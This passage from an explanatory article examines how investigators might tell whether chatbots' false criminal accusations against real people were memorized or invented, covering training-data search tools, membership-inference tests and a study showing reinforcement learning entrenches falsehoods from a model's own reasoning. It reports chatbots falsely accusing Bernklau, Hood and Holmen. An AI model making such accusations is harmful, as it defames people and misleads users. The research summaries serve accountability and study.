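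It is also not certain that the error came from training. Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, pointed out in the same broadcast that Copilot combines ChatGPT with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The system may have fetched Bernklau's articles while answering and mixed up the roles as it summarized them. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the false claims disappeared for three days and then returned. This fits either explanation, because a temporary block would have changed neither the model's weights nor the articles on the web.

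The case also lacks a comparison group. Thousands of reporters have written about crime, and if having their names appear next to crime words were enough, Copilot should have accused many of them. Asking the same version of Copilot about a hundred other court reporters would have shown whether their profession put them at risk or whether something else led to the accusations against Bernklau.

ChatGPT falsely presented Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty in a bribery case he had reported, and claimed that he had served time in prison. Hood had been company secretary of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. According to Information Age, he told journalists and officials about bribery there in 2005, police raided the company in 2010, and some of those involved went to prison. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) notes that the Supreme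 Court of Victoria commended his courage.

Every part of this claim except Hood's role appears in true news reports: his name, the company, the bribes and the prison sentences. Articles about him would normally have called him the whistleblower, so if the model trained on them, it learned that he was connected with the scandal but got his role backwards. But no one outside OpenAI knows which articles the model trained on, or can rule out a garbled text that called him guilty.

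ChatGPT made the accusation more than once. Rappler reports that members of the public alerted Hood to it, and according to TRT World, the news agency AFP got a similar false answer after his lawyers had written to OpenAI on 21 March 2023. ChatGPT probably didn't retrieve the accusation from the internet, since it ordinarily had no internet access that spring. Hood's planned lawsuit might have forced OpenAI to disclose what its training data contained about him, but he told The Courier that he dropped it, mainly because of the cost.

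In both cases, real texts put the person's name near the crime. Nobody has found any such text about Holmen, so invention is more likely in his case than in the other two, though not proven.

### Falsehoods a model learns from its own output

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) shows that a model can invent claims not only when answering users but also during training, and that it may then retain what it invented.

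This can happen in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The score usually depends on the final answer, but training on a high-scoring attempt also makes its reasoning more probable. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after stating in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona. Training then reinforces the false statement along with the answer.

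Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two from Ai2's Olmo family, on two sets of 3,609 questions each. One set was about stories and articles that the models had already been trained on, and the other was general trivia. Each model attempted every question eight times. When a model got a question right in some attempts but not all, the researchers picked one correct attempt at random. They had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, find a false statement in that attempt's reasoning by checking it against the story or the web. One of the researchers checked 200 of the trivia statements by hand and found that 98 percent were false.

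They then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three plausible alternatives. Recall is the share of these questions on which the model picks the falsehood. They measured it at eight points during training and calculated a memorization score:

memorization score = average recall after the update − recall just before it

If a model picks the falsehoods 40 percent of the time before training on them and 44 percent afterwards, the score is 4 points. As controls, Atmakuru and Goyal used false statements from the models' attempts at 1,000 questions that they kept out of training. They also examined statements from attempts that ended in a wrong answer. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

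| Where the false statement appeared | Stories | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt with a correct final answer | 5.66 | 4.01 |
| Attempt with a wrong final answer | −0.17 | −1.98 |
| Attempt at a question kept out of training | 0.47 | −0.13 |

Across both sets, recall rose by 4.83 points for falsehoods in correct attempts and by 0.17 points for the untrained controls. The models did not learn the falsehoods in incorrect attempts, although these came from the same models and the same training questions. Generating a falsehood is therefore not enough for a model to learn it, and the increase seems to come from the reward.

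Models often propose something in their reasoning and then correct it. On the trivia questions, falsehoods that the models retracted scored almost the same on average as the others, at 3.83 and 3.91 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. Labelling errors may explain some of this similarity, but they were too rare to hide a large difference. A manual check found that the labels were right for 87 percent of the retracted statements and 91 percent of the others.

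The effect also lasted through a second round of training on the same questions, after which the models recalled the falsehoods about as well as they had just after learning them. When the researchers replaced one alternative with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the update than before. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, where few attempts succeed and the training method rewards each success more heavily.

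An increase of about five points is modest, and it strengthened tendencies the models already had. Before the update, they picked the falsehoods about 40 percent of the time on trivia and 74 percent on the stories, compared with 25 percent for random choice. Picking an option from a list is also much easier than producing the claim unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal say that their scores do not show how often a model would state the falsehood in an ordinary answer. They did find that the falsehood's log-probability, given the original question, rose sharply after the update and stayed high, with no comparable rise for the controls. This measure is closer to what a chatbot does, but it doesn't count false answers.

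None of the experiments involved accusations against private people. An accusation could enter a model this way only if a training question led the model to write about the person. That is more likely for someone like Hood, who is connected with a well-known scandal, than for Holmen.

If reinforcement learning does teach a model an accusation that no human wrote, the accusation becomes a memorized one, as it can through distillation, and later users may get it repeatedly. The evidence would be in the attempts the model generated during reinforcement learning, if the developer kept them, and not in the pre-training data. Comparing versions of the model saved before and after this stage could show whether the accusation became more probable, but only retraining without the suspect attempts would show directly that they caused the increase.

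### News reports as later training data

A false claim that becomes famous gets written about. After a German broadcaster reported on Bernklau's case, a journalist at The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was. *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot now correctly answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Copilot appeared to rely on the broadcaster's report, although most of the sources it cited had nothing to do with him.

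Copilot seems to have fetched that report from the web, but developers can also train later models on such reports. A model might learn that the accusation was false, or it might learn the link between the name and the crime without the denial. Atmakuru and Goyal's result on retractions makes the second outcome a reasonable concern, though they studied models' own reasoning, not news articles. Reports can also introduce new mistakes. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, an article about the false claim against Holmen, mentions an earlier case in which a chatbot confused a court reporter with the criminals he wrote about. The details match Bernklau's case, but the article names ChatGPT instead of Copilot.

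The dates of the documents therefore matter as much as their content. Holmen received his answer seven months before noyb made his case public. A search of a newer training corpus will probably find his name near the word "murder", but that isn't evidence of where the original answer came from. If a newer model repeated the accusation, however, news reports about the case could be its source. In Hood's case, AFP ran its test after the dispute became public, but ChatGPT then had little knowledge of events after 2021, so coverage of the dispute is unlikely to have caused the false answer.

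Two versions of a model can make the same false accusation for different reasons, one because it invented the claim and the other because it trained on news about it. An investigator therefore has to identify the exact version that produced the accusation and find out when each stage of its training ended. The product's name doesn't identify the version, because companies replace the model behind a chatbot without renaming it.

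## Can a search of the training data settle the question?

Once an investigator knows which version of a model produced an accusation, the most direct check is to search that version's training corpus for it. This takes seconds if the corpus is indexed, but interpreting the results is harder. Even if the search finds a document containing the accusation, the model may not have learned it from that document. The search can also miss the document the model did learn it from.

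### How to search trillions of words

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index in advance. For exact phrases, the usual index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For a corpus of eight words, "the mayor met the man the mayor fired", it looks like this:

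| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 8 | fired |
| 5 | man the mayor fired |
| 7 | mayor fired |
| 2 | mayor met the man the mayor fired |
| 3 | met the man the mayor fired |
| 4 | the man the mayor fired |
| 6 | the mayor fired |
| 1 | the mayor met the man the mayor fired |

All occurrences of a phrase end up next to each other. "The mayor" begins the last two rows, so it occurs twice, at positions 6 and 1. To find those rows, the program compares the phrase with the middle row, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats. A list of a trillion rows takes about 40 halvings.

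In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such indexes for several public corpora. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one large machine, and counting a phrase then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Their tool also accepts AND and OR, so it can find documents that contain a name and any of several crime words. Newer corpora take more computing resources to index. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 52 terabytes and at least 60,000 processor hours for the 6 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's pre-training data.

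OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues built on infini-gram, starts from a model's answer instead of a query. It finds the longest runs of words that also occur in the corpus and keeps the most unusual, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by relevance. This suits a curious reader better than an investigator, who should query the index directly. OLMoTrace selects long, rare phrases, so it may drop the few common words that make up the accusation, and if a phrase occurs in more than ten documents, it picks ten at random.

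OLMoTrace ranks documents with BM25, a formula that search engines also use to find documents by keyword:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

Here, f is how often the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. Each repetition of the word raises the fraction by less than the one before, and greater document length lowers it. IDF, the weight for rarity, is roughly the natural logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the word. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, a surname found in 40 of them has a weight of about 18, while "fraud", if found in 3 million, has a weight of about 7. BM25 can find a reworded accusation that shares enough words with the query, but it ignores word order, so "The mayor accused the clerk" and "the clerk accused the mayor" get the same score. BM25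 also measures only resemblance, whereas gradient-based methods such as influence functions are meant to estimate a document's effect on the model.

Search by meaning converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It can find paraphrases and, with a suitable model, translations, but it also returns many passages that only share a topic. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) describe a search that keeps word order but accepts similar words. In a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. An exact search for the first phrase misses every occurrence of the second, while SoftMatcha 2 finds both. It also returns "olympics silver medalist", which is a different claim, and a search for "convicted" could likewise return "acquitted".

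### A search for a fictional bookkeeper

Suppose a chatbot states that a court in Bremen convicted Ilse Vörnhagen, a fictional bookkeeper, of embezzling from a children's charity in 2016. No such conviction exists. An investigator with the whole corpus would run at least six searches:

| Search | What a hit would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation with her name, in the answer's wording | The model could have learned the claim from this text | That the text caused the answer |
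| Her name in other forms: "Voernhagen", "Vornhagen", "Vörnhagen, Ilse", "Ilse V." | The corpus mentions her, or someone with a similar name | That any text accuses her |
| Namesakes, by adding other towns, jobs and ages | If another Ilse Vörnhagen embezzled money, the claim may be recombined | That the model mixed up the two women |
| Translations, such as her name with "Untreue" or "veruntreut" | The model could have learned the claim in German and stated it in English | That the German text caused the answer |
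| The accusation without her name: embezzlement, children's charity, Bremen, 2016 | A real case may have supplied the details | How her name became attached to it |
| Her name near crime words | Some text connects her with a crime | Whether she was the culprit, a witness or the charity's auditor |

The spelling variants matter because an exact index stores tokens, and a capital letter or a preceding space can change a word's tokens. A search for "Ilse V.", a form German newspapers use for defendants, will also match many other women.

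Searching without the name can reveal a recombined claim that the other searches miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar problem with copied code whose variables have been renamed. Each new name interrupts the match, so OLMoTrace finds only short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first. On extracts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. If a model put Vörnhagen's name in place of a real defendant's, the match with the original report would break at every mention.

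The search for her name near crime words will produce false leads, so someone has to read the passage around each match. Liu, Min and colleagues found single documents of 20 million tokens, in which a name and the word "fraud" could be thousands of pages apart. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) automated this step for ordinary factual questions. They searched the 97 million documents used to pre-train a family of small models called nanochat. For each question, they retrieved the top 100 documents by BM25 and looked for the known answer in them. A language model then read up to 256 words on either side of each match and judged whether the passage answered the question. For questions people had typed into Google, the answer appeared in a retrieved document 73.9 percent of the time, but only 66.2 percent of the questions passed the final check, so about one in ten of the questions with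 a match had only coincidental ones.

### If the search finds the accusation

A forum post that accuses Vörnhagen of embezzlement shows that the claim was available for the model to learn, but not that the model learned it there, or at all. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

Models fail to learn much of what their training data contains. One nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6 percent of the Google questions whose answers Gu and colleagues had found in its data, and 0.8 percent of the others. That roughly 25-fold difference is good evidence that these searches detect something real, but the model still failed on about four out of five supported questions. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on answers found in more than 50 documents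 as on answers found in one to five, so a model is least likely to retain text like a single forum post about a private person. Still larger models may retain more of it, and nobody has run this test on accusations.

A match can also be a coincidence, especially if it is short. Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with ordinary sentences that were not in their training data. The longest run that an output shared with the training corpus averaged 13 to 18 tokens. For *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) selected texts that OLMo 2 had not trained on and discarded any that overlapped heavily with its corpus. About 5 percent of all 13-token runs in the remaining texts still occurred somewhere in the training data. A matching phrase such as "was sentenced to three years in prison for embezzling funds" is therefore weak evidence of memorization. A match that includes her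 full name, the charity and the same wrong date is much harder to explain as chance.

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's errors have a basis in a corpus. They collected the names of software packages that models had told users to import but that were not in the official Python index. Of 73 such names from OLMo, 28 (38 percent) occurred in its training corpus. For one version of Meta's Llama 3, they searched a public web corpus because Meta has not published that model's training data, and they found 21 of 29 names (72 percent). When they read a sample of the matches, some names belonged to a file in somebody's private project or to a function inside another package. In those cases, the corpus contained the name but no claim that a package by that name could be installed.

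They got a very different result for false accounts of meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes never overlapped. They took 100 such accounts from each of three models and checked whether any document contained both names, a much looser test than looking for a description of a meeting. Few accounts passed even this test, so most seem to be inventions. These errors resemble a false accusation more closely than the package names do, since they connect a real person with an event that never happened. Models also named the wrong colleges for US senators when the right ones were in the corpus, so finding an accurate article about Vörnhagen wouldn't rule out invention.

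Counting how often phrases occur in the training data is a poor shortcut. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted phrases in 1.3 trillion tokens of training data to test whether the counts could predict a model's mistakes. Given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the correctly answered question had the more common wording only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The test also measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model had memorized them.

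### If the search finds nothing

An empty result supports invention only to the extent that the search would have found the accusation if it had been there. Let c be the probability that the search finds the text, supposing that the model did learn the claim from text. If an invented claim always produces an empty result, then:

odds of memorization after the search = odds before × (1 − c)

If the odds start even, an empty result lowers the probability of memorization to about 9 percent when c is 90 percent, but only to 41 percent when c is 30 percent.

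For exact copies, c is close to 100 percent. Barmina and colleagues tested their search tool on 360 passages from its indexed corpora. It found the text of every passage and the source document for 357. The other three each occurred in more than ten documents. An investigator could estimate c for rewordings by choosing accusations from the corpus, having someone paraphrase or translate them, and counting how many the search recovers.

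The result also depends on how many documents the investigator examines. *Beyond Questions* (2026) checked statements by 20 models against the ten most relevant passages from a reference collection. An automated judge labelled 43.8 percent of the statements as neither supported nor contradicted, partly because the ten passages sometimes lacked a fact that might be elsewhere in the collection. In one case, the passages placed a college in Kolkata but did not mention Rajarhat, the part of the city the model had named.

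Outsiders who can't see a model's corpus often search the web instead. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles and checked a sample of their claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. Of these claims, 68.4 percent were true, 1.2 percent were false, and 30.5 percent could not be verified. An unverifiable claim may come from a deleted page or a page outside the selected sites, or the model may have invented it. The unverifiable share would presumably be much larger for claims about a bookkeeper with no public role.

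### Text that a search can miss

Even a search of a published corpus can miss the text from which a model learned an accusation, most often because the accusation was paraphrased. Yoneda and colleagues checked whether questions from standard AI tests had leaked into a web corpus. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions. Their softer search flagged another 36, of which 29 were real leaks, close variants with an added comma or a changed number. A news story retold from scratch could escape both methods. Models forget paraphrased facts more slowly, so the accusations they retain best may be among the hardest to find.

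Some of the text may no longer exist in its original form. Developers filter web pages and remove duplicates before training, and may discard the raw versions. Others publish only lists of web addresses, and Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that the pages behind them can change or disappear. If Vörnhagen had persuaded a forum to delete a post about her, a search of the current page would miss the text the model was trained on.

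Licences keep other text private. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained mostly on open data but also on material licensed from Genios, a German press and business archive. Its developers publish statistics about the Genios text but not the text itself. The missing share may be small, but a newspaper archive is one of the most likely sources of an accusation against a German bookkeeper, so searching 95 percent of the corpus doesn't make c 95 percent. Conversations with users leave a similar gap when companies train on them.

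Post-training data is easy to overlook because there is so little of it. OLMoTrace covers it, but a search of pre-training data alone does not. A search also misses the text that a model generates during reinforcement learning, unless the developer saves it. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, about 27 to 55 percent of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions.

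Finding an accusation in the corpus may also not settle the question if the text is synthetic. Suppose the search finds an accusation against Vörnhagen in an article that another model wrote. That model may have invented the claim or learned it from a newspaper. Finding out would require searching that model's corpus, which may not be public.

The same difficulty arises when developers build a model on an earlier one. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a research agent. Its developers published the agent-training pipeline but started from a model whose pre-training data is not fully available. The older data still matters, as Barmina and colleagues found when they studied a Danish model that began as an English one. The extra training only modestly reduced its long verbatim copying from the English corpus.

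### Which models outsiders can check

Zingg and colleagues sorted models by openness as of October 2026. Combined with what developers report about their own releases, their list gives roughly this picture:

| What the developer publishes | Examples | What an outsider can search |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor training data | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 | The web, as a substitute |
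| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 | The web, as a substitute |
| Weights and most of the data | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 | The published part |
| Weights and data from every stage | Ai2's OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 | The published training corpus |

Shi and colleagues compared several open models and found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave complete access to data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training. Newer models have since joined them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that all of the model's training datasets can be downloaded, and its developers also released the example answers and preference data used in post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of data mixtures and saved versions of the model from every major training stage.

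None of the real accusations described so far came from a model in the table's last row. An outsider needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to search the training data of the models that made them.

Outsiders must partly trust the developer even when a corpus is fully published, because they have no practical way to prove that a large model's weights came from it. Retraining the model would be very expensive and, as Zingg and colleagues explain, would almost certainly produce different weights from the same data, because large-scale training involves some randomness. Researchers have verified the training of models with about a billion parameters, but the method is not yet efficient enough for the largest ones. A developer could therefore leave a damaging document out of the published corpus, and a claim the model had memorized from it would look invented. Developers also have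 a legal reason not to publish, since anyone can search an open corpus for private or copyrighted material and sue over it.

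## Can membership inference show that an allegation was in the training data?

Outsiders cannot search the training data behind the false claims about Holmen, Hood and Bernklau. Instead, they usually use membership inference, a statistical test that uses only a model's response to a text to assess whether that text was in the training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so an unusually high probability may be a sign that the model was trained on the text. For a single document, this effect is real but usually too weak to prove that the document was in the training data.

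### How to score a text

A tester runs the text through the model, records the log-probability of every token and combines them into a score. If the score is above a threshold, the test flags the text as a member of the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) defines the most common scores. In the formulas below, ℓ is the log-probability of one token and T is the number of tokens.

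| Score | Formula | Correction for predictable text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | (sum of ℓ) / T | None |
| zlib | (sum of ℓ) / compressed size in bytes | Repetitive text compresses well, which lowers its score |
| Min-K% | mean of the lowest K percent of the ℓ values | Leaves out the easy tokens |
| Reference ratio | (sum of ℓ − sum of ℓ under a second model) / T | Subtracts the result from a model that did not train on the text |

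Suppose the log-probabilities of a ten-token sentence add up to −20. Its loss score is −2. If zlib, a compression program, shrinks the sentence to 50 bytes, its zlib score is −0.4. If the two least probable tokens, perhaps parts of a rare surname, have log-probabilities of −8 and −6, its Min-20% score is −7. If the second model's log-probabilities add up to −23, the reference ratio is 0.3.

The corrections help separate memorization from ordinary fluency. A reference model does this best because it also assigns a high probability to stock phrases such as "The defendant pleaded not guilty", so the subtraction cancels out their high probability.

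Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But anyone who accuses a developer needs a test with few false alarms, so a more useful figure is the share of members the test detects when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags only 1 percent of non-members.

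Many commercial services return only text, without log-probabilities. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, work around this by giving the model a text up to a certain word, asking for the next word many times, and measuring how often the result matches the real word or comes close to it in meaning. They do this for each word, with and without unrelated text in front. To limit costs on commercial models, they took ten samples per word in each condition. At that rate, a 300-word forum post would take about 6,000 samples.

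### A test of a text, not of a claim

Membership inference requires a candidate document. If someone finds a forum post accusing Ilse Vörnhagen, the fictional bookkeeper, they can use the test to estimate whether that post was in the training data. noyb found no document that accused Holmen, so it had no text to test.

The chatbot's answer can't replace the missing document, because the model gives high probabilities to the words it generates whether it memorized the claim or invented it. The investigator could write a sentence to test, such as "Ilse Vörnhagen embezzled money from a charity", but it may never have appeared anywhere in that form. The sentence is also very short, and membership can be harder to infer from short texts. In an experiment on scientific papers, Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.587 when they scored only the first 16 tokens of each paper, and 0.726 when they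 scored 4,096.

Even the file format matters. The researchers trained a model on some papers in LaTeX, the code many scientists write in, and then scored text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. Only about a third of the effect remained. An investigator who copies an article from a printed newspaper may similarly lose part of the signal.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, propose a test for whether the training data contained any information about a given person. The test doesn't require a document. The tester supplies a few clues about the person and questions the model using techniques from police interviews, and a classifier then compares the answers. The best AUC for people was 0.97, so models seem to respond quite differently about people who were in their training data than about people who weren't.

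However, the theory behind this test assumes that a model never produces facts about a person who was absent from its training data. That assumption is too strong for judging a disputed accusation. Under it, ChatGPT's correct statement that Holmen comes from Trondheim would prove that the data mentioned him, but a lucky guess would also explain the statement. Even a sound positive result would show only that the data mentioned the person, not that it contained any accusation against them.

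A matching record may also belong to a namesake. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that someone else can share all the details the tester knows. Only a data set that covers a whole population would rule this out.

### An experiment with a twin model

Most evaluations of membership inference compare texts that were in the training data with texts that were not, and the two groups often differ in other ways. Banaei and colleagues instead used a coin flip to decide which texts to include. They took OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, after 4 trillion tokens of pre-training and re-ran Ai2's 50-billion-token mid-training stage with the data in its original order.

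They inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs into this data, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They had matched the two documents in each pair by source, length and how hard they were to predict. The coin flip determined which one replaced some of the original training text and which one stayed out. The model that Ai2 had released served as a twin, because it had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced text.

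The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which neither document was already in the data and the model trained on the inserted one once. To check this, the researchers searched all the pre-training and mid-training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. Training raised the average log-probability of the inserted documents by 0.0221 more than that of their partners, a relative gain of about 2 percent in the probability of each token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs.

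The average gain is too consistent to be due to chance, but the gain rarely shows that a particular document was in the training data. Its standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, which is larger than the average. With the twin as reference, the test had an AUC of 0.767, but it detected only 3.8 percent of members at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

Two refinements helped. The standardized ratio divides a document's average difference from the reference by the standard error of that average:

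standardized ratio = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √T)

The researchers reduce T somewhat here because neighbouring tokens are not independent. The standardized ratio is higher for documents whose tokens consistently became more probable, and it identified 8.8 percent of members. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4 percent. With the plain ratio, separate thresholds identified 52 percent of the Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 percent of the scientific papers.

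These figures depend on having a very good reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught, one threshold | Members caught, standardized ratio and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 at best | 1.6% at best | Not applicable |
| Public version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 20.2% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 31.4% |

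Nobody investigating a real accusation would have the twin. An outsider with enough computing power could train the model in the third row for OLMo 2, since Ai2 publishes the data and the recipe, but could train neither model for ChatGPT. A developer could train both, but searching its own corpus would be cheaper.

Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. The researchers inserted scientific papers different numbers of times. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, they detected 6 percent of the papers inserted once, 14 percent of those inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each rests on about 100 pairs and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. They suggest that the test starts to detect most members somewhere between four and eight copies. A newspaper story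 copied by dozens of websites could appear that often, but a single forum post would not.

The trace persists through further training, though it weakens. Documents inserted early in mid-training kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end of the stage, while those inserted last kept 82 percent. The early documents had higher peaks because the model changes more per step at the beginning of the stage, so both groups ended up about equally detectable. After Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89 percent of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

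Comparison with the twin also showed that scientific papers the researchers had never inserted became more probable, by 0.0421 on average, because the model had trained on so many other papers. This is nearly twice the 0.0232 that a paper gained from being in the training data. If a model trained on thousands of court reports from one newspaper, another report from that newspaper could look as if it had been in the training data when it had not.

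The study covers one small model at one stage of its training, and larger models may retain single documents better. However, each inserted document came at the start of a block of text that the model processes as a unit, which probably made the document easier to detect.

### What a positive result is worth

Suppose an investigator finds a post accusing Vörnhagen and estimates, before any test, a 10 percent probability that it was in the training data. The odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives these results at a 1 percent false-positive rate:

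| Test | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score without a reference model | 1.6 | 15% | 9.9% |
| Reference ratio with the twin | 3.8 | 30% | 9.7% |
| Standardized ratio with the twin | 8.8 | 49% | 9.3% |
| Standardized ratio and separate thresholds | 31.4 | 78% | 7.1% |

Only the last test makes membership clearly more probable than not, and it requires both the twin and absent texts of the same type. A negative result does little to clear a company. It barely changes the estimate (right-hand column), because even the best test misses more than two thirds of members.

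The problem gets worse if the investigator tests many documents. Suppose a web search turns up 1,000 pages that connect Vörnhagen's name with embezzlement, and 2 of them were in the training data. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test will flag about 10 of the other 998 and, with the plain reference ratio, will probably miss both of the pages that were in the training data. Banaei and colleagues calculate that more than 99 of 100 flagged documents in such a pool would be false alarms.

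*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes limiting the share of false alarms among the documents that a tester names as training data, instead of the share of non-members that the test flags. It notes that the usual error rates are averages, which guarantee nothing about any individual text. Banaei and colleagues applied this kind of control with a 5 percent limit. In pools where half the documents were members, they identified none of the 4,832 members with the plain reference ratio and about 54 with the standardized ratio. The method therefore protects developers from false accusations mostly because it produces almost no accusations.

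### When the comparison texts differ in kind

Some published tests appear far more accurate than this, often because their members and non-members come from different years. Yi and Li tested commercial models on Wikipedia texts, treating those about events in 2015 and 2016 as members and those about events between March and September 2025 as non-members. A test can separate these groups by subject matter alone. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple classifiers that did not use the model at all beat the best reported membership tests on several benchmarks.

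For OLMO-DETECT, Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and text quality. They ran 18 tests on versions of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Both zlib, one of the oldest and simplest scores, and a much more elaborate method reached the best AUC, 0.68. Across the tests that need no labelled examples, the average AUC rose only slightly with model size, from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.61 for the largest.

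Much of that limited success came from collections of mathematics problems, where the more effective tests averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. On general web pages, where an accusation is most likely to appear, the AUC was 0.62.

The zlib score did much worse in the KTH experiment, with an AUC of 0.517, probably because Banaei and colleagues paired documents that were equally hard to predict. A score that mainly measures difficulty could not tell such documents apart. Shi and colleagues did not match for difficulty, and many of their members occurred several times in the corpus, about nine times for web pages.

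When Shi and colleagues dropped the matching, the AUC of individual tests changed by up to 0.42, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for a score equivalent to the loss score and fell by 0.31 for zlib. Two experts using standard methods on the same model and document could therefore reach opposite conclusions if the comparison texts were badly chosen.

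### Near-copies and paraphrases

News stories exist in many slightly different versions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied 200 stories with near-copies on other sites. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model 128 times, randomly varying which exact texts it trained on. They set the test's thresholds in the usual way, with the near-copies absent, so that it would flag 1 percent of texts that were not in the training data. When a near-copy was in the training data but the exact text was not, the test flagged 99.7 percent of the stories.

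Removing near-duplicates before training did not solve the problem. After a standard clean-up, the researchers retrained the model on the remaining versions, which were less than 80 percent similar to the original by a measure of shared phrases. The test's thresholds were meant to flag 5 percent of non-members, but it flagged between 92 and 99 percent of the originals, which were not in the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues could detect that the model had trained on some version of the text with an AUC of 0.98. They advise testers to report only that, and to make no finding about the exact version.

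In a defamation case, it may be enough to show that some version of a text was in the training data, since any text that makes the accusation can be the source of a memorized claim. But one near-copy may make the accusation while another denies it. Suppose a news agency reports that a court convicted Vörnhagen, and an hour later corrects the report to say that the court acquitted her. The two reports share almost all their words, so even if the model trained only on the correction, a test of the first report would very probably flag it as training data.

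Paraphrases cause the opposite error. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewritten texts that kept the meaning of the originals but little of their wording. When they tested the originals, the scores of leading tests fell sharply, although the models had still learned the content. The researchers were concerned about developers who rewrite copyrighted works to hide their use, but people who retell a rumour in their own words unintentionally have the same effect. Membership inference can therefore miss a rumour that accuses Vörnhagen, even though it can flag a report that clears her.

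### Why nobody knows the error rate for a closed model

The probabilities above are all based on a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Banaei and colleagues could measure that rate because they controlled the training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can measure it for a commercial model, so membership inference can't prove what such a model was trained on.

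The relevant false positive rate is the probability that a model trained without the disputed text would still score above the threshold. To measure it directly, a tester would have to retrain the model many times without that text. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the retraining even if they did.

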